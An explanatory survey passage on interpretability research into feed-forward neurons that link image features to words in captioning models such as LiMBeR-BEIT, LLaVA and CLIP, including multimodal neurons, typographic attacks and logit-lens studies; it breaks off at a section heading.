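# Feed-forward neurons that link image features to words when a language model captions an image

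## How a language model captions an image, and what a feed-forward neuron does

Image captioning means producing a short text that describes a picture. Many current systems do this with a large language model, a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. These systems connect the model to an image encoder, a second network that turns a picture into vectors, or lists of numbers. Somewhere in the combined system, numbers that represent patches of colour and shape lead the model to produce a word such as "horse".

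Researchers have looked for the link between image features and words in the language model's feed-forward layers, among other places. These layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all such models. Each layer consists of thousands of small units called neurons. Researchers became interested in single neurons after earlier work on text-only models reported "knowledge neurons" tied to particular facts. The similar claim for captioning is that some neurons respond to parts of an image and make the model more likely to produce related words.

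### One picture, followed through the model

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, examined a captioning model simple enough to follow from end to end. The software resizes the picture to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. An image encoder named BEIT turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The projector, which in this model is a single trained linear layer, then converts each vector into a new one of 4,096 numbers, the same length as the word vectors of the language model, GPT-J. These 196 new vectors are the image tokens. The words "A picture of" follow them, so GPT-J receives 199 vectors in a row. GPT-J takes in image tokens the same way it takes in word vectors, but an image token need not lie near the vector of any actual word.

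At each of the 199 positions GPT-J keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the input vector at that position. Each of the model's 28 layers then adds two things to it:

h_new = h_old + a + m

Here a is the output of the attention layer and m is the output of the feed-forward layer. Attention updates the running vector at each position with a weighted mix of information from earlier positions. The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the running vector at the final position by the unembedding, a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Schwettmann and colleagues take the most probable token, add it to the end of the input and run the model again to get the next one.

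A neuron that is active on an image patch showing a horse adds its output at that patch's position, but the model predicts the next word from the final position. The neuron can therefore affect the caption only if attention in a later layer carries its contribution to the final position.

Generating a caption word by word also creates a confound, which *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) calls "LM runoff". Once the model has written "the beach", it can predict "building a sandcastle" from its knowledge of English, even if it hasn't detected the sandcastle in the picture. A correct word in a caption is therefore weak evidence that the matching image feature produced it, and the evidence gets weaker further along the sentence.

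### The feed-forward layer and its neurons

With small constant terms left out, the feed-forward layer computes

m = W_out σ(W_in h)

In GPT-J, the matrix W_in turns the 4,096 numbers of the running vector h into a list of 16,384. The activation function σ then acts on each entry separately. GPT-J uses GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. W_out then converts the list back to 4,096 numbers.

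The same computation can be written as a sum with one term for each entry of the long list:

m = A_1 w_out,1 + A_2 w_out,2 + … + A_16384 w_out,16384, where A_k = σ(w_in,k · h)

Each term is one feed-forward neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of its input vector w_in,k with the residual stream to compute its activation A_k, a single number that measures how well the two match. It then adds its output vector w_out,k, scaled by the activation, to the residual stream. Both vectors are fixed after training, but the activation depends on the input. The same neuron operates on every token, so its activation also varies by position. GPT-J has 28 × 16,384 = 458,752 feed-forward neurons, which produce about 91 million activations on a 199-token captioning prompt.

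Researchers label neurons by layer and position within the layer. For example, L14.u2019 is unit 2019 in layer 14 of GPT-J, and Schwettmann and colleagues present it as a detector of horses. Others capitalize the "U", as in L20.U188. A label identifies a neuron only within one trained model, so unit 2019 in layer 14 of another network would be related to horses only by coincidence.

The input to the feed-forward layer differs between models. In GPT-J, it is the running vector from the previous layer, so a neuron cannot use information that attention gathers in the same layer. In models built on Llama, a family of language models from Meta, attention runs first, and the feed-forward layer receives the sum of its output and the running vector. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) use this second form of the equation in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, with a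 + h in place of h.

### Keys, values and decoded tokens

The equation gives a neuron's computation but not its purpose. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed an answer that most later work on captioning neurons adopts. They interpret the layer as a memory in which each neuron's input vector is a key that matches certain patterns in the text so far, and its output vector is the value stored under that key. The layer returns a sum of many values, each weighted by how well its key matched, whereas an ordinary lookup returns only one.

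They tested both parts of this interpretation on a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. For the keys, they sampled ten neurons from each layer and collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated each neuron most. Annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, so even in text a key rarely stood for a single thing. Patterns in the lower layers were often just a shared last word, such as "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often a topic, such as television shows. The annotators saw only the strongest examples, so the result doesn't show what else activates a neuron more weakly.

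Geva and colleagues multiplied each value, a neuron's output vector, by the model's output embedding, which serves as the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, as if the output vector were the final state of the residual stream. The highest-scoring tokens are the neuron's decoded tokens. In GPT-J, for example, L8.u14504 decodes to "upstairs", "homeowners", "apartments" and "houses", while L10.u927 decodes to the fragments "onds", "rog", "lys" and "arrow". Schwettmann and colleagues list both among the neurons that score highest for particular images.

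Decoding takes little compute because it needs only the weights and no input. The order of the tokens is the same for any positive activation. When the activation is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector, which lowers the scores of the tokens at the top of its list.

The method assumes that all layers of the model write in the same vector space as the last one, an assumption Geva and colleagues themselves call naïve. The unembedding is trained to read the residual stream after the final layer. A neuron in a middle layer writes into a stream that many later layers will still read and change, so its output vector may not yet represent a word in a form the unembedding can read.

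Their figures suggest that the assumption holds better in deeper layers. They checked how often a neuron's top decoded token matched the next word in the text that activated the neuron most. The rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10, then rose quickly from layer 11 to reach 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. Most neurons still had no match, though an exact match with one particular next word is a strict test.

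This matters for captioning because many of the neurons that Schwettmann and colleagues single out lie in the first half of GPT-J. They make the same assumption, which they describe as simplifying. A readable list like that of L8.u14504 would be unlikely if the assumption were badly wrong for that neuron. An unreadable list is harder to interpret, because the neuron may have no word-like function, or it may write something that the unembedding cannot read until later layers turn it into words.

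Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's combined output was not the top token of any single neuron in it. A neuron whose decoded tokens include "horse" is therefore at best one of hundreds that contribute to the layer's output.

### The gated neurons of newer models

Two vectors per neuron suffice for GPT-J and for the model of Geva and colleagues. Llama and most newer open models use a gated feed-forward layer, usually of a type called SwiGLU; *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among them. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives the computation neuron by neuron. Each neuron has two input vectors, w_gate and w_in, and takes the dot product of each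 with the normalised residual stream. This gives two numbers, x_gate and x_in. The neuron then adds to the residual stream

Swish(x_gate) · x_in · w_out

where Swish is a smooth function much like GELU. The key-value reading survives the change, with the product of the first two factors as the weight on the value.

In a gated feed-forward layer, "the neuron's activation" is ambiguous. It can mean Swish(x_gate), the output of the activation function, or the whole product Swish(x_gate) · x_in, which scales the output vector. Suppose that Swish(x_gate) equals 2 for two neurons, and that x_in is 0.1 for one and −3 for the other. The neurons are equally active by the first definition, but their activations are 0.2 and −6 by the second. The first neuron adds very little to the layer's output, while the second strongly lowers the scores of the tokens its output vector decodes to.

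Papers on captioning models use "activation" in different ways. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, record the output of the activation function. Pan and colleagues, like Sato and Takagi (2025) in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, write the older, ungated equation for their Llama-based models. That equation has a single coefficient for each neuron, but in these models the coefficient is the product of two factors. A formula that multiplies the coefficient by the output vector is exact only if it uses the full product. A map of where in an image a neuron is "active" can also differ depending on whether it shows the activation function's output or the full product.

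A gated neuron can also respond to something without promoting it. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* describes "depletion neurons", which detect a direction in the residual stream with their gate vector and then remove it. If such a neuron were active on every picture of a horse, it might be erasing the information about the horse.

### Four captioning models

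Most of the evidence on captioning neurons comes from four set-ups, which differ in how the picture reaches the language model.

| Set-up | Image encoder | Projector | Image tokens | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiMBeR-BEIT | BEIT-Large | one linear layer | 196 | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters |
| LLaVA (13B version) | ViT-L/14 from CLIP | projection layer | 256 | LLaMA-2-13B-Chat |
| InstructBLIP | ViT-g/14 | Q-Former, then a projection layer | 32 | Vicuna-7B |
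| MiniGPT-4 | ViT | one linear layer | 64 | Llama-2-7B |

Merullo and colleagues built LiMBeR-BEIT, the model followed above, to find out whether vision models and language models represent the world similarly enough for a linear map to connect them. They kept both networks frozen, or unchanged, and trained only the projector, on captioned images from the web. GPT-J had learned from text alone, and BEIT had learned by predicting hidden parts of images, without captions or labels. Any link between a picture and a word must therefore come from the projector's roughly four million weights or from structure that the two networks already had. This is the cleanest of the four designs for studying neurons, because GPT-J's neurons were never trained on anything visual.

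The design is clean, but its captions are vague. When Merullo and colleagues showed the system photographs of 50 kinds of animal, its captions named the right animal 13% of the time with BEIT as the encoder. They did so 43% of the time with an encoder trained to classify images, 59% with CLIP, which is trained to match images with their captions, and 0.4% with an untrained encoder. BEIT's mistakes were sensible, though. On a standard measure of closeness between word meanings, its wrong animals were about as close to the right ones as CLIP's were.

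Merullo and colleagues report that BEIT's captions scored 22.3 and CLIP's 54.9 on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with human captions. The metric was CIDEr-D, which rewards a caption for using the informative words that human captions share. These scores don't support Schwettmann and colleagues' description of the BEIT captions as on par with CLIP's. LiMBeR-BEIT is thus a better place to look for neurons that link a picture to "animal" or "vehicle" than for neurons that distinguish a squirrel from a rabbit.

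LLaVA comes in more than one version. Pan and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter version in the table, while Xu and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, or 352,256 in all. GPT-J has more neurons, but its layers are about the same size because its ungated neurons have two vectors each, while LLaVA's gated neurons have three. A layer of 11,008 gated neurons therefore has slightly more weights than a layer of 16,384 ungated ones. LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, so it learned from captions as well as pictures. If a neuron in LLaVA responds to a concept, the encoder may already have partly linked the image to language before the language model begins.

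InstructBLIP differs most from the others. Its encoder produces 256 vectors, which pass through a Q-Former, a small transformer that uses a fixed set of trained query vectors to extract information from them. The Q-Former outputs only 32 vectors, and each may combine information from anywhere in the image. In LiMBeR-BEIT or LLaVA, a researcher can map a neuron's activations onto the grid of patches to see which part of the image it responded to. This is impossible with a Q-Former. Pan and colleagues ran this kind of test only on LLaVA.

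For this reason, Sato and Takagi chose the version of MiniGPT-4 without a Q-Former, which joins the vectors of four adjacent patches into one image token. The 64 tokens therefore form a grid of 16 by 4 instead of 8 by 8, so a neuron's response has much lower spatial resolution in one direction than in the other.

The first question about any neuron in these models is whether it encodes a visual feature, meaning that its activation is high on image tokens that show, say, a horse and low on those that do not. The second is whether it links that feature to a word, so that the output vector it adds in response to a horse raises the score of "horse" more than the scores of unrelated tokens. The third is whether the caption depends on the neuron. This cannot be determined from its activation and output vector, because hundreds of other neurons and all the later layers also affect the word the model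 produces.

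## Three meanings of "multimodal neuron", and the first examples in CLIP

Researchers often call neurons that link image features to words "multimodal neurons". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name to AI research for units in CLIP's image encoder. Later papers apply it to units in language models and set different requirements for what counts, so a result about one kind of multimodal neuron may not hold for another.

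Goh and colleagues use "multimodal neuron" to mean a unit in a vision model that responds to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words. The written words are part of the image, such as "spider" printed on a white background, and the unit never receives word tokens. Schwettmann and colleagues mean a feed-forward neuron in a language model that is active on part of an image and raises the scores of related words. Xu and colleagues mean a feed-forward neuron that is strongly active on both image tokens and text tokens.

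| Definition | Location of the unit | What activates it | Effect on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | image encoder | one concept in photographs, drawings and pictured words | no requirement |
| Schwettmann and colleagues | language model | part of an image | must promote a related word |
| Xu and colleagues | language model | image tokens and text tokens | no requirement |

A neuron can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Xu and colleagues describe a neuron in LLaVA that is active on image patches showing doughnuts and on the pieces of the word "doughnuts" in the accompanying text. That makes it multimodal by their definition, but they recorded only its activations, not its effect on the model's output. When the model processes the token "doughnuts", the word is already in the text, so the neuron might be promoting whatever tends to come next, such as "on a plate".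 It might also be a depletion neuron that removes the doughnut direction from the residual stream. In either case it would not make the word "doughnut" more likely, and so would fail the definition of Schwettmann and colleagues. The definition of Goh and colleagues would require a unit in LLaVA's image encoder that responds to a photograph of a doughnut shop's sign, and this neuron's activations don't show whether one exists.

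Some recent papers use the term even more broadly. *Better Together* (2025) measures how strongly each neuron's activations on images correlate with its activations on the matching texts, in a network trained without paired examples. Most of the neurons it reports on show a strong correlation, but a neuron can do so without representing a concept that a person could name. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) extends the idea to models that take sound as input.

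### The brain recordings behind the name

Multimodal neurons are named by comparison with neurons in the human brain. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from electrodes implanted in the brains of human patients. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to drawings of her and to her written name. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a later recording, in which a neuron in the hippocampus fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey, for her written and spoken name and, less strongly, for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* reports a neuron in the amygdala that responded to the picture, the smell and the written name of a banana.

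Some neuroscientists connect such cells with the "grandmother neuron", a hypothetical cell that responds only to one complex thing, such as a person's grandmother. *An extension of the localist representation theory* argues that the brain uses grandmother cells widely. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their own units this way, because the units also respond, more weakly, to associated things. A Barack Obama neuron responds to Michelle Obama, for example, and a "morning" neuron to pictures of breakfast. They also worry that the term "concept neuron" would encourage people to read too much into the units. They prefer to think of each unit as a visual version of a topic, active for things that tend to come up together.

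### What Goh and colleagues found in CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained the two together on images and captions from the internet, so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. CLIP can classify images without further training. A user encodes a list of labels, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the label whose vector is closest to the image's.

Goh and colleagues studied versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet, a convolutional network. Each unit applies the same small filter at every position in the image. They focused on the final convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 units in the model they examined most closely. The only layer after it is an attention layer, which combines all positions into a single vector for the whole image.

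To find out what a unit responds to, the researchers looked at the photographs and images of English words that activated it most. They also used feature visualisation, in which an optimiser adjusts an artificial image until the unit is highly active. Unit 244, known as the Spider-Man neuron, responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings and spider-themed icons, and to the written word "spider". By comparison, a person detector in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

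The images that activate a neuron most strongly can make it look more selective than it is, so the team also studied a few neurons across their whole range of activation. Donald Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They collected about 650 images that activated one such neuron to different degrees, and a person sorted them into categories without seeing the activations. Of the images that activated the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump. These included caricatures, effigies and political symbols as well as photographs. Pictures of close associates such as Mike Pence activated it more weakly. Photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags produced negative values, which the network sets to zero before passing the neuron's output on.

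This is good evidence that a very high activation means Trump. It is weaker evidence that a picture of Trump produces a high activation, because the team chose the images by their activation and not by their content. The team acknowledges this limit. To partly address it, they searched the internet for pictures of named people giving speeches and compared the median activation for each person.

A second neuron responded most strongly to flags, country names and other symbols of East African countries. Medium activations were far more common, and the labelled images at that level mostly reflected people's ethnicity. Anyone who looked only at the top images would have called the neuron a detector of national symbols and missed most of what activates it. Xu and colleagues run the same risk with language-model neurons, because they classify each neuron by the 50 samples that activate it most.

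To estimate how common clear cases are, Goh and colleagues sampled 50 units from the final convolutional layer. They judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, meaning that each unit responds to several unrelated but recognisable things. They could not interpret the other 6%. With only 50 units, the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share runs from 64% to 88%. They also made these judgements themselves, and only for the last convolutional layer, where one would expect the most abstract units.

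The polysemantic units often responded to things that were superficially related. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which suggests that the link was their similar spelling. Another responded to actors and velociraptors.

CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it can recognise, and represents them with combinations of neurons instead. It represents emotions similarly. The neurons that contribute most to "surprised", for instance, are ones for celebration and shock. To check such links, the team ran CLIP on a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the top neuron for an emotion, and found that the score of the matching emotion word rose. This shows that the neuron can push CLIP's output towards the word, but not how much the output depends on that neuron when CLIP processes an ordinary photograph.

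These are all convolutional units in an image encoder, not feed-forward neurons in the sense used for GPT-J and LLaVA. CLIP scores how well a text matches a picture but does not write captions. The findings matter for captioning mainly because LLaVA's CLIP encoder, though a transformer rather than a ResNet, may similarly bring together different depictions of a concept.

### Typographic attacks

If the same units respond to an object and to its written name, writing on a picture should change how CLIP classifies it. Goh and colleagues tested this by printing the word "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua. The probability of "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%, and CLIP gave "pizza" 83.7%. They call this a typographic attack. They then tried such attacks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. CLIP labelled 95.4% of the photographs "waste container"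 when "trash" was printed on them, and 36.4% "piggy bank" when dollar signs were. The text changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels.

The team found both attacks by examining individual units. For example, the unit that responds to piggy banks also responds to dollar signs and the words "price" and "cheap". Its responses therefore predicted an error of the whole model, which is better evidence than a set of hand-picked pictures. But the attack doesn't establish that this unit causes the error, because CLIP would make the same mistake if words and objects activated separate units that both pushed the output towards "piggy bank".

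Newer work on CLIP models with transformer encoders gives some support to this second explanation. These encoders turn the picture into image tokens and add a class token, an extra vector whose final state represents the whole picture. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict either the object or the printed word from the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. Attention layers added both kinds of information, whereas feed-forward layers tended to make it harder to recover.

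Hufe and colleagues then stopped selected attention heads from contributing to the class token. A head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer, each with its own weights. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, doing this to at most 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy on pictures with misleading text by up to 22.06 percentage points. Accuracy on the ordinary pictures fell by less than one point.

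Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, reached a similar result with a different method. They learned a separate set of sparse features for each head and found that many heads had features mostly about printed text or mostly about objects. When they shifted the attention of the text heads away from the image tokens, accuracy under typographic attack improved by up to 46.9% across five CLIP models, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by up to 1%.

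In these models, printed words affect the output largely through attention heads that researchers can suppress without much harm to object recognition. Typographic attacks therefore do not require a unit that responds the same way to the word and the object. The result doesn't rule out such units, because both teams intervened on attention heads rather than single neurons, and the ResNets that Goh and colleagues studied have attention only at the very end.

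### Feed-forward neurons in CLIP's transformer

CLIP's transformer encoders contain feed-forward neurons like those in GPT-J. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied what these neurons contribute to the final image vector. As in a captioning model, attention must carry a neuron's output from an image patch to the position that produces the model's output, which in CLIP is the class token.

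They distinguish three kinds of effect. A neuron's direct effect is what it writes at the class token, multiplied by P, the matrix that turns the final class token into CLIP's output vector. For feed-forward neurons this effect is nearly the same for every picture, so it reveals little. The indirect effect is the total change in the output, through every path, from replacing the neuron's activation with its average and running the rest of the network. But other neurons often encode the same concept and make up for the loss (self-repair).

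The second-order effect lies between these two. It counts only what later attention layers pick up from the neuron and pass straight to the output. With normalisation terms left out, the second-order effect of a neuron in layer l on picture I is

φ(I) = Σ_l′ Σ_h Σ_i [p_i(I) · a_i,l′,h(I)] · [P V_l′,h w_out]

The sums run over all later layers l′, heads h in each layer, and tokens i. In the first bracket, p_i is the neuron's activation at token i, and a is the share of its attention that the class token gives to token i in that head. In the second bracket, w_out is the neuron's output vector and V is the matrix that the head applies to whatever it attends to. Suppose the neuron has an activation of 3 on one patch, and the class token gives that patch 20% of its attention in a later head. That path then contributes 0.6 times the vector in the second bracket. The picture affects the numbers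 in the first bracket but not this vector.

A neuron may also change where later heads attend, and it may activate or suppress neurons in later feed-forward layers. The formula leaves out both effects.

Most of the experiments used a CLIP transformer with 12 layers, and the second-order effects were largest in layers 8 to 10. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the activations of all neurons in layer 9 with their averages and ran the rest of the network, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. When they instead replaced only the neurons' second-order effects with averages, accuracy was 29.6%.

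They see the gap as an advantage of their method, since self-repair masks neurons' effects under ordinary ablation. But the two numbers also measure different things. The second-order calculation keeps the rest of the network as it was with the neurons intact, so later layers can't compensate. The 29.6% therefore reflects how much the layer contributes when CLIP runs undisturbed. The 52.3% reflects how well CLIP performs without these neurons' normal activity, which is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether an output depends on a neuron.

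The second-order effects are also sparse. Gandelsman and colleagues report that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of pictures. To test this, they replaced each neuron's effect with its average on every picture except those where the effect was large, and accuracy hardly changed. Replacing the effect only on the 100 pictures where it was largest clearly lowered accuracy. They did this for all neurons in a layer at once, so the result describes the layer better than any single neuron in it.

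Many of these neurons respond to several unrelated things, even though each matters for few pictures. The team approximated each neuron's second-order effect with a single direction in CLIP's output space. Replacing the effects of a whole layer with these approximations barely reduced accuracy, even though in layer 9 the main direction accounted for only 48.2% of the variance. Because images and texts share this output space, the team could also express each direction as a weighted sum of text vectors, chosen, for example, from those for the 30,000 most common English words.

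Some of the resulting descriptions are fairly coherent. The top words for neuron 4 in layer 9 include "snowy" and "frost". For neuron 2914 in the same layer, they are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", which mix boats, cars and a kind of cloud. A sum of up to 128 texts will nearly always contain some odd words, so such a list is weak evidence on its own. The pictures on which neuron 2914 has its largest effects support its list, since they show both cars and boats.

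The team also used these mixtures to fool CLIP. To make it mistake one object for another, they looked for words that shared neurons with the wrong answer, then had an image generator draw the right object together with the things those words name. On average, CLIP mistook 22.7% of the dog pictures for deer, compared with 0.3% when the team chose the neurons at random. For ships and trucks, the figures were 5.7% and 0%. The success rates are mostly low, but they suggest that the mixed meanings affect what CLIP does and do not come only from how the researchers describe neurons.

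### Is a CLIP neuron one thing?

Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, studied the same kind of unit as Goh and colleagues, in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet. They split each unit's contribution to the output by the head of the final attention layer that carries it. One direction in CLIP's output space was enough to describe a unit's contribution through one head, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 70.7% when they used only these directions. Accuracy fell to 66.9% with one direction for each whole unit and was 70.0% with four.

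Unit 624, for example, contributes most to pictures of butterflies, and the words that best describe its contribution include "butterfly" and "wings". Through head 21, however, it contributes most to pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. A unit with one clear meaning on the input side can therefore have several related effects on the output, depending on which head processes its signal. Even after splitting units by head, Bu and Gandelsman still found combinations of a unit and a head that responded to unrelated things.

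*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares the original units of a CLIP transformer with sparse features learned from the same layers. It scores each unit or feature by how closely the pictures that activate it resemble one another. The best original unit in each layer scored 0.01, while the best sparse features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. The paper calls the original units neurons, but they are single coordinates of the residual stream or of CLIP's output vector, not feed-forward neurons. These coordinates take middling values on most pictures, which lowers their scores. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the feed-forward neurons that Gandelsman and colleagues studied, whose effects are already sparse.

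Some feed-forward neurons in CLIP have a large influence but seem to stand for no concept. In many vision transformers, a few image tokens, often in plain background areas, develop unusually large vectors and attract much of the attention. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced these tokens in one CLIP model to a small group of neurons. Fewer than ten neurons in one layer were consistently very active on them. The team could move the large vectors to any patch they chose by copying the activations of such neurons there and setting them to zero elsewhere. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

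These few neurons control where CLIP keeps information about the picture as a whole. Setting them to zero everywhere lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, a drop that could be mistaken for evidence that they detect something important in the pictures. When Jiang and colleagues moved the large vectors onto printed text, the patches there lost their local content, and CLIP's robustness to typographic attacks improved by 43%.

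## Where image features become words: in the projector or in later layers

A captioning model has to convert an image into words somewhere between its image encoder and the last layer of its language model. One possibility is that the projector does all of this conversion. The image token for a patch of horse would then lie close to the vector of the word "horse", and the language model would process it much like the typed word. A feed-forward neuron active on that patch would be an ordinary text neuron responding to what is effectively a word.

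Alternatively, the projector may pass on visual information in some other form, which the language model's layers then turn into words. In that case, feed-forward neurons may do part of the translation.

### The test on LiMBeR-BEIT

Schwettmann and colleagues tested the first possibility on 1,000 random COCO photographs. For each image token, they found the five vocabulary tokens whose input vectors pointed in the most similar direction, as measured by cosine similarity. They did the same for 1,000 random vectors. They scored the resulting lists with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a text fits a picture, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a text with the human captions.

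| Text | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens nearest to random vectors | 19.22 | .3286 |
| Tokens nearest to image tokens | 19.17 | .3291 |
| The model's own captions | 23.62 | .5251 |
| Nouns from human captions | 27.89 | .4470 |

The tokens nearest to the image tokens matched the pictures no better than the tokens nearest to random vectors. Their CLIPScores did not differ significantly in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap D between two cumulative distributions (D = .037, p > .5). With 1,000 scores in each group, a D of about .06 would have been significant at the 5% level, so the test could have detected a fairly small difference. D was above .9 between the image tokens and the human nouns.

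In a photograph of a snowboarder, for example, the tokens nearest to one patch were "heels", "merits", "flames", "platform" and "fledged", but the model captioned the picture "A person jumping on the ice". GPT-J receives nothing about a picture except its image tokens, so they must contain whatever led it to write "ice". The test shows that the projector doesn't place image tokens near the vectors of the right words, but the tokens could still carry the same information in directions that GPT-J's layers can use, far from any single word vector.

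In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) replaced some of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens with an average image token before the language model received them. When they replaced the tokens covering an object and those next to them, about 33 in all, LLaVA stopped mentioning the object in 72% of the cases where it had originally done so. Replacing 40 random tokens had this effect in only 2% of cases. The projector's output therefore already contains the information LLaVA needs to name an object, mostly at the object's own location.

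### Reading words from image tokens in other models

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, repeated the nearest-word test on LLaVA-1.5 and similar models. For each image token inside the labelled box around an object, they checked whether the object's name was among the five nearest words. It was for only about 2% of these tokens at the input, and for about 10% after the seventh layer. The measure is strict, because a box also contains some background and a token near "pony" doesn't count as a match for "horse".

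Fan and colleagues also found that roughly 40% of the image tokens were nearly the same for every picture, and that removing them did not lower LLaVA's scores. An average over all patches, like the one in the table above, could therefore hide a few readable tokens among many empty ones. This probably doesn't fully explain the LiMBeR-BEIT result, because Schwettmann and colleagues also compared the best-scoring patch of each picture and still found no difference from random vectors.

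Another way to look for words is the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding after each layer, as if that layer were the last. When Neo and colleagues applied it to 170 pictures with large objects, the top-scoring token was the correct object name at 23.7% of the object's positions. This figure uses the best layer for each picture, which inflates it somewhat. On average the best layer was about the 26th of 33, counting the input as one. Some tokens were more specific than the object's name, such as "diam", probably the start of "diamond", on a patterned sweater. In the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B, the correct name scored highest at 6.5% of the object's positions, again in a late layer.

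The logit lens, like decoded tokens, relies on the assumption that every layer uses the same vector space as the final layer, so this evidence does not establish that the language model gradually turns image tokens into words. A word could become readable in layer 26 because the model has only just identified the object, or because the model identified it much earlier and has only just converted that information into a form that the unembedding can score.

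Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the second explanation in *LatentLens*. They ran three million short image descriptions through each language model and stored the residual stream at many of the words, in eight layers. They then found the stored vectors closest to each image token. A stored vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" reflects the words before it, whereas the input vector for "clocks" is the same in every sentence. They used GPT-5 to judge whether any of the five closest matches described that token's image patch, and its judgments agreed with those of human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases.

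Averaged over 15 models and all layers tested, the judge found a fitting description for 68% of image tokens with this method, compared with 32% with the nearest input vectors and 24% with the logit lens. The judge was lenient, since it also accepted loosely related words and words for things elsewhere in the picture. As a rough baseline, it found a fitting description for 12% of image tokens from a projector that Krojer and colleagues trained for only 100 steps.

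### Does it matter whether the image encoder learned from language?

Words are easier to find in LLaVA's image tokens than in LiMBeR-BEIT's. This might be because LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, which learned from images with text, while LiMBeR-BEIT's learned from images alone. Krojer and colleagues tested this by combining three language models with three encoders and training only the projector. Two of the encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, had learned from images with text, and the third, DINOv2, from images alone.

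The language model affected how readable the image tokens were more than the encoder did. With OLMo-7B, the nearest input vectors gave a fitting word for 34% to 62% of image tokens from the input onward, whichever encoder supplied them. With Qwen2-7B, the share stayed below 20%, not far above the rough baseline. The models with DINOv2 wrote worse captions, scoring about 4.4 out of 10 against 6.8 for the others, but their image tokens were about as readable as the others'.

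The result for LiMBeR-BEIT therefore does not hold in general, even for encoders that never learned from text. Its simple projector doesn't explain the result. When Krojer and colleagues replaced the three-layer projector in one of the CLIP models with a single linear layer, the share of readable tokens, measured with their own method, stayed close to 72%. They did not test BEIT or GPT-J, so the cause could lie in either network, or in how Schwettmann and colleagues scored the words.

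In the published snowboarder example from LiMBeR-BEIT, the fragment "+++" is among the five nearest tokens for 6 of the 35 patches listed. This suggests that the image tokens share a large common component, which could hide the smaller differences between a patch of snow and a patch of sky. Krojer and colleagues found a similar problem in three of the six ready-made models they also tested, where a few stored vectors were the closest match for most image tokens regardless of the picture. After they rescaled each dimension separately for images and text, the share of readable tokens rose to between 50% and 80% across all layers. The original scores don't show whether the same correction would reveal words in LiMBeR-BEIT.

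### Between a picture and a vocabulary word

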